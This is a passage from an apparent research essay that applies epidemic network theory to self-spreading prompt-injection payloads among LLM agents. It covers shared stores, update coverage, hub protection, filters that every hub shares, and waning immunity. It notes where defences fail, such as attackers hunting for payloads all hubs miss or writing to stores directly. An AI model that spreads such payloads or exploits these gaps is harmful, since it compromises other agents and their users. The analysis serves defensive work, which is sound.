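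Stores with the same R can differ in how likely an outbreak is to take off. In the first case, an infected agent always contaminates its stores, but a contaminated store has only a 2% chance of infecting each user (w = 1, r = 0.02). In the second, an infected agent has only a 2% chance of contaminating each of its stores, but a contaminated store infects every user (w = 0.02, r = 1). R is 1.98 in both cases. In a very large population, one infected agent would start a large outbreak with probability 96% in the first case but only 3% in the second, where the agent usually contaminates neither of its stores.

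If the attacker can write to a store directly, the probability is about 80% in both cases. So an operator who relies on agents rarely contaminating a store also has to keep outsiders from writing to it.

### How many agents an update has to reach

If a provider protects agents at random, the share left unprotected must be smaller than 1/(κT) to prevent large outbreaks. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Immunization of complex networks* derives a similar condition for SIS, in which the permitted share goes to zero as ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit. Random immunisation of an infinite scale-free network would therefore have to cover every node. In the paper's simulations on a map of part of the internet, immunising 25% of the 6,313 nodes at random reduced the steady level of infection by less than half.

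On the example network at T = 0.5, at most 5.6% of agents can remain unprotected. If every agent had six contacts instead, R would be 2.5 and that share could be up to 40%.

For human diseases, this is a strong argument against relying on random vaccination, because reaching more than 94% of a population is very difficult. The theorem still holds for agents, but a provider may be able to update that share of its agents in a day. The update has to work against the payload in use, since an escape variant can make every agent susceptible again.

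Agents pinned to an old model or running on their owners' computers can bring the problem back. The extent depends on which agents they are as well as how many.

| Agents that miss the update | Share of all agents | R among them at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 5% | 0.89 |
| Chosen at random | 10% | 1.8 |
| Ordinary agents in contact only with one another | 2% | 1.5 |
| All the hubs | 2% | 16.7 |

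An update that reaches 98% of agents is more than enough if the other 2% are scattered at random, but far from enough if they are the hubs. Leaving 12 of the 200 hubs without the update would bring R to about 1. Owners may be especially inclined to pin a hub to its current version, because many people would notice if an upgrade changed its behaviour. Agents that one company runs on its own computers are also likely to contact one another often. A provider that reports only the percentage of agents updated could therefore miss a serious risk.

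Limiting the number of messages hubs send would greatly lower the required coverage. Yang, Ren and colleagues found in *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity* that random immunisation works much better when every infected host makes the same number of contacts. At T = 0.5, if the hubs on the example network infected no more agents than ordinary agents do, R would be 1.7, and protecting 40% of agents at random would be enough.

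### Protecting the hubs

Immunizing the hubs first stops an infection with far fewer immune hosts. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's simulations on a scale-free network, immunizing about 16% of hosts, starting with the best connected, was enough to end the infection.

On the example network, protecting only the hubs, which are 2% of agents, raises the threshold from 0.028 to 0.50. The payload can then spread only through contacts between ordinary agents, as it does when it avoids hubs, so the branching factor falls to 1.99 and R at T = 0.5 is 0.99. Because R is only just below 1, a slightly more infectious payload could still spread among the ordinary agents.

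An operator first has to know which agents are the hubs. *Halting viruses in scale-free networks* shows that a scale-free network has a threshold again if every host above a certain number of contacts stays healthy, but also notes that detailed maps of most networks do not exist. In the example network, missing one hub in ten would raise R at T = 0.5 from 0.99 to 2.7.

In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed immunising random contacts of random hosts, which requires no map of the network. Christakis and Fowler later chose their sentinels in a similar way. On scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, immunising about 25% of hosts by this method was enough to stop an epidemic. By the paper's equations, the example network at T = 0.5 would need about 18% of hosts immunised, compared with more than 94% under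 random immunisation.

Betweenness may also be a better guide than the number of contacts to which agents to protect. A host's betweenness measures how many of the shortest routes between other hosts pass through it, and *Epidemic processes in complex networks* describes a strategy based on it as one of the most effective. In *MoltGraph*, the top 1% of agents accounted for 46% of all betweenness in the contact network but only 10–12% of connections. Some agents with fairly few contacts may therefore be worth protecting because they connect otherwise separate groups.

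Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that hubs matter in populations based on language models. They simulated 10,000 agents whose responses came from four models, including GPT-4o. Pairs of agents repeatedly tried to agree on one of two words, guided by their last five interactions. Once the population had settled on one word, the researchers introduced agents that always used the other. On the network where contacts were most unequally distributed, a median of 3% of agents was enough to change the population's choice if they were hubs, compared with 16% if placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest contacts.

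These percentages can't be used as infection thresholds, because an agent in this game may need several interactions before it changes its word, while a single message can carry a payload. The experiment's standard rule also picks a random connection for each interaction, so hubs take part more often than other agents. The results show how much influence hubs have under that rule, but not that real hubs behave this way.

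### When the protected hubs share a flaw

Hub protection is less reliable if all the hubs run the same model or filter. Suppose each hub's protection works against 95% of payloads. If the hubs failed independently, about ten of the 200 would be susceptible to a typical payload, and R at T = 0.5 would be 1.8. If they all fail on the same payloads, R is 0.99 for 95% of payloads. For the other 5%, which an attacker will look for, every hub is susceptible and R is 17.7, the same as with no protection.

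If the hubs have their own model, a payload that works only on that model can spread among them with an R of 16.7. If the hubs were divided equally among four models and the payload worked on only one, R would fall to 4.2, still well above 1. The hubs have so many contacts with one another that even a quarter of them can sustain an outbreak.

Zha and Wang's restrictions on what an agent may do after it reads outside content would offer better protection against a shared flaw. Restricting 200 hubs would also disrupt less work than restricting all 10,000 agents, although the hubs probably do much of the most valuable work. The software that enforces the restrictions could still have a flaw that every hub shares.

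### Immunity that wears off

These calculations treat protection as permanent, but an operator may protect an agent for only a limited time after cleaning it. Epidemiologists represent temporary immunity with the SIRS model, in which a recovered host eventually becomes susceptible again. This model reduces to SIR if immunity never ends and to SIS if it ends immediately.

Physicists have disagreed about whether temporary immunity restores a threshold on networks with hubs. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) suggested that when the exponent is above 3, whether the threshold vanishes depends on whether the infection can persist at a steady level. It can under SIS, where the threshold vanishes, but not under SIR, where the threshold is finite. SIRS, in which immunity is temporary, also allows a steady level, so its threshold should vanish too. In *Collective versus hub activation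 of epidemic phases on networks* (2015), Ferreira, Sander and Pastor-Satorras argued that even slight immunity produces a finite threshold. Under SIS, a hub and its contacts can keep reinfecting one another for a very long time, but temporary immunity interrupts this.

He, Dhara and Mukherjee proved in April 2026 that the threshold is zero after all (*Waning Immunity Fails to Restore a Positive Epidemic Threshold on Power–Law Networks*). Their theorem covers random networks in which every host has at least three contacts and contact numbers follow a power law with any exponent above 2. If all n hosts are infected at the start, the infection survives for at least exp(n¹⁻ᵟ) units of time, for any δ between 0 and 1, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. This holds for every positive infection rate and every positive rate of losing immunity. If the infection starts in a single random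 host, the probability of surviving that long is lower but does not shrink to zero as the network grows.

He and colleagues agree that a single hub and its contacts cannot keep the infection going for that long. Their proof uses hubs whose contacts are also hubs. While the central hub is immune, enough of the surrounding hubs remain active to reinfect it later. A large power-law network contains many such groups, and if the infection dies out in some, others can reinfect them.

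The theorem applies to very large networks and gives little guidance for a population of 10,000 agents. At best, the proof guarantees that a group made of a hub, k neighbouring hubs and k further contacts of each neighbour stays infected for at least exp(k^(1/1600)) average infectious periods, once k is large enough. Even if k is a million, this is less than three infectious periods. The infection may well last much longer than that, but the proof does not establish how large a real network must be for the theorem to apply. The earlier simulations could still be correct for networks of ordinary size.

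Immunity would wane among agents if each gained protection after an infection and later lost it at its own time. For example, an operator might require human approval for a cleaned agent's messages, then lift the requirement after a few days. A warning saved in an agent's memory might also disappear as new entries replace it. Cowpox's protection similarly wanes when the cure drops out of an agent's album. An ordinary reset does not count because it gives no immunity.

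The theorem assumes that hosts recover and lose immunity at independent random times. A model upgrade that removes an old protection isn't waning in this sense either, because all the agents lose their immunity together. A provider can also break the assumption by cleaning all the agents and shared stores at once, which would end the outbreak even on a network where the threshold is zero. If the provider misses one copy of the payload, the outbreak can begin again as soon as the temporary protection ends.
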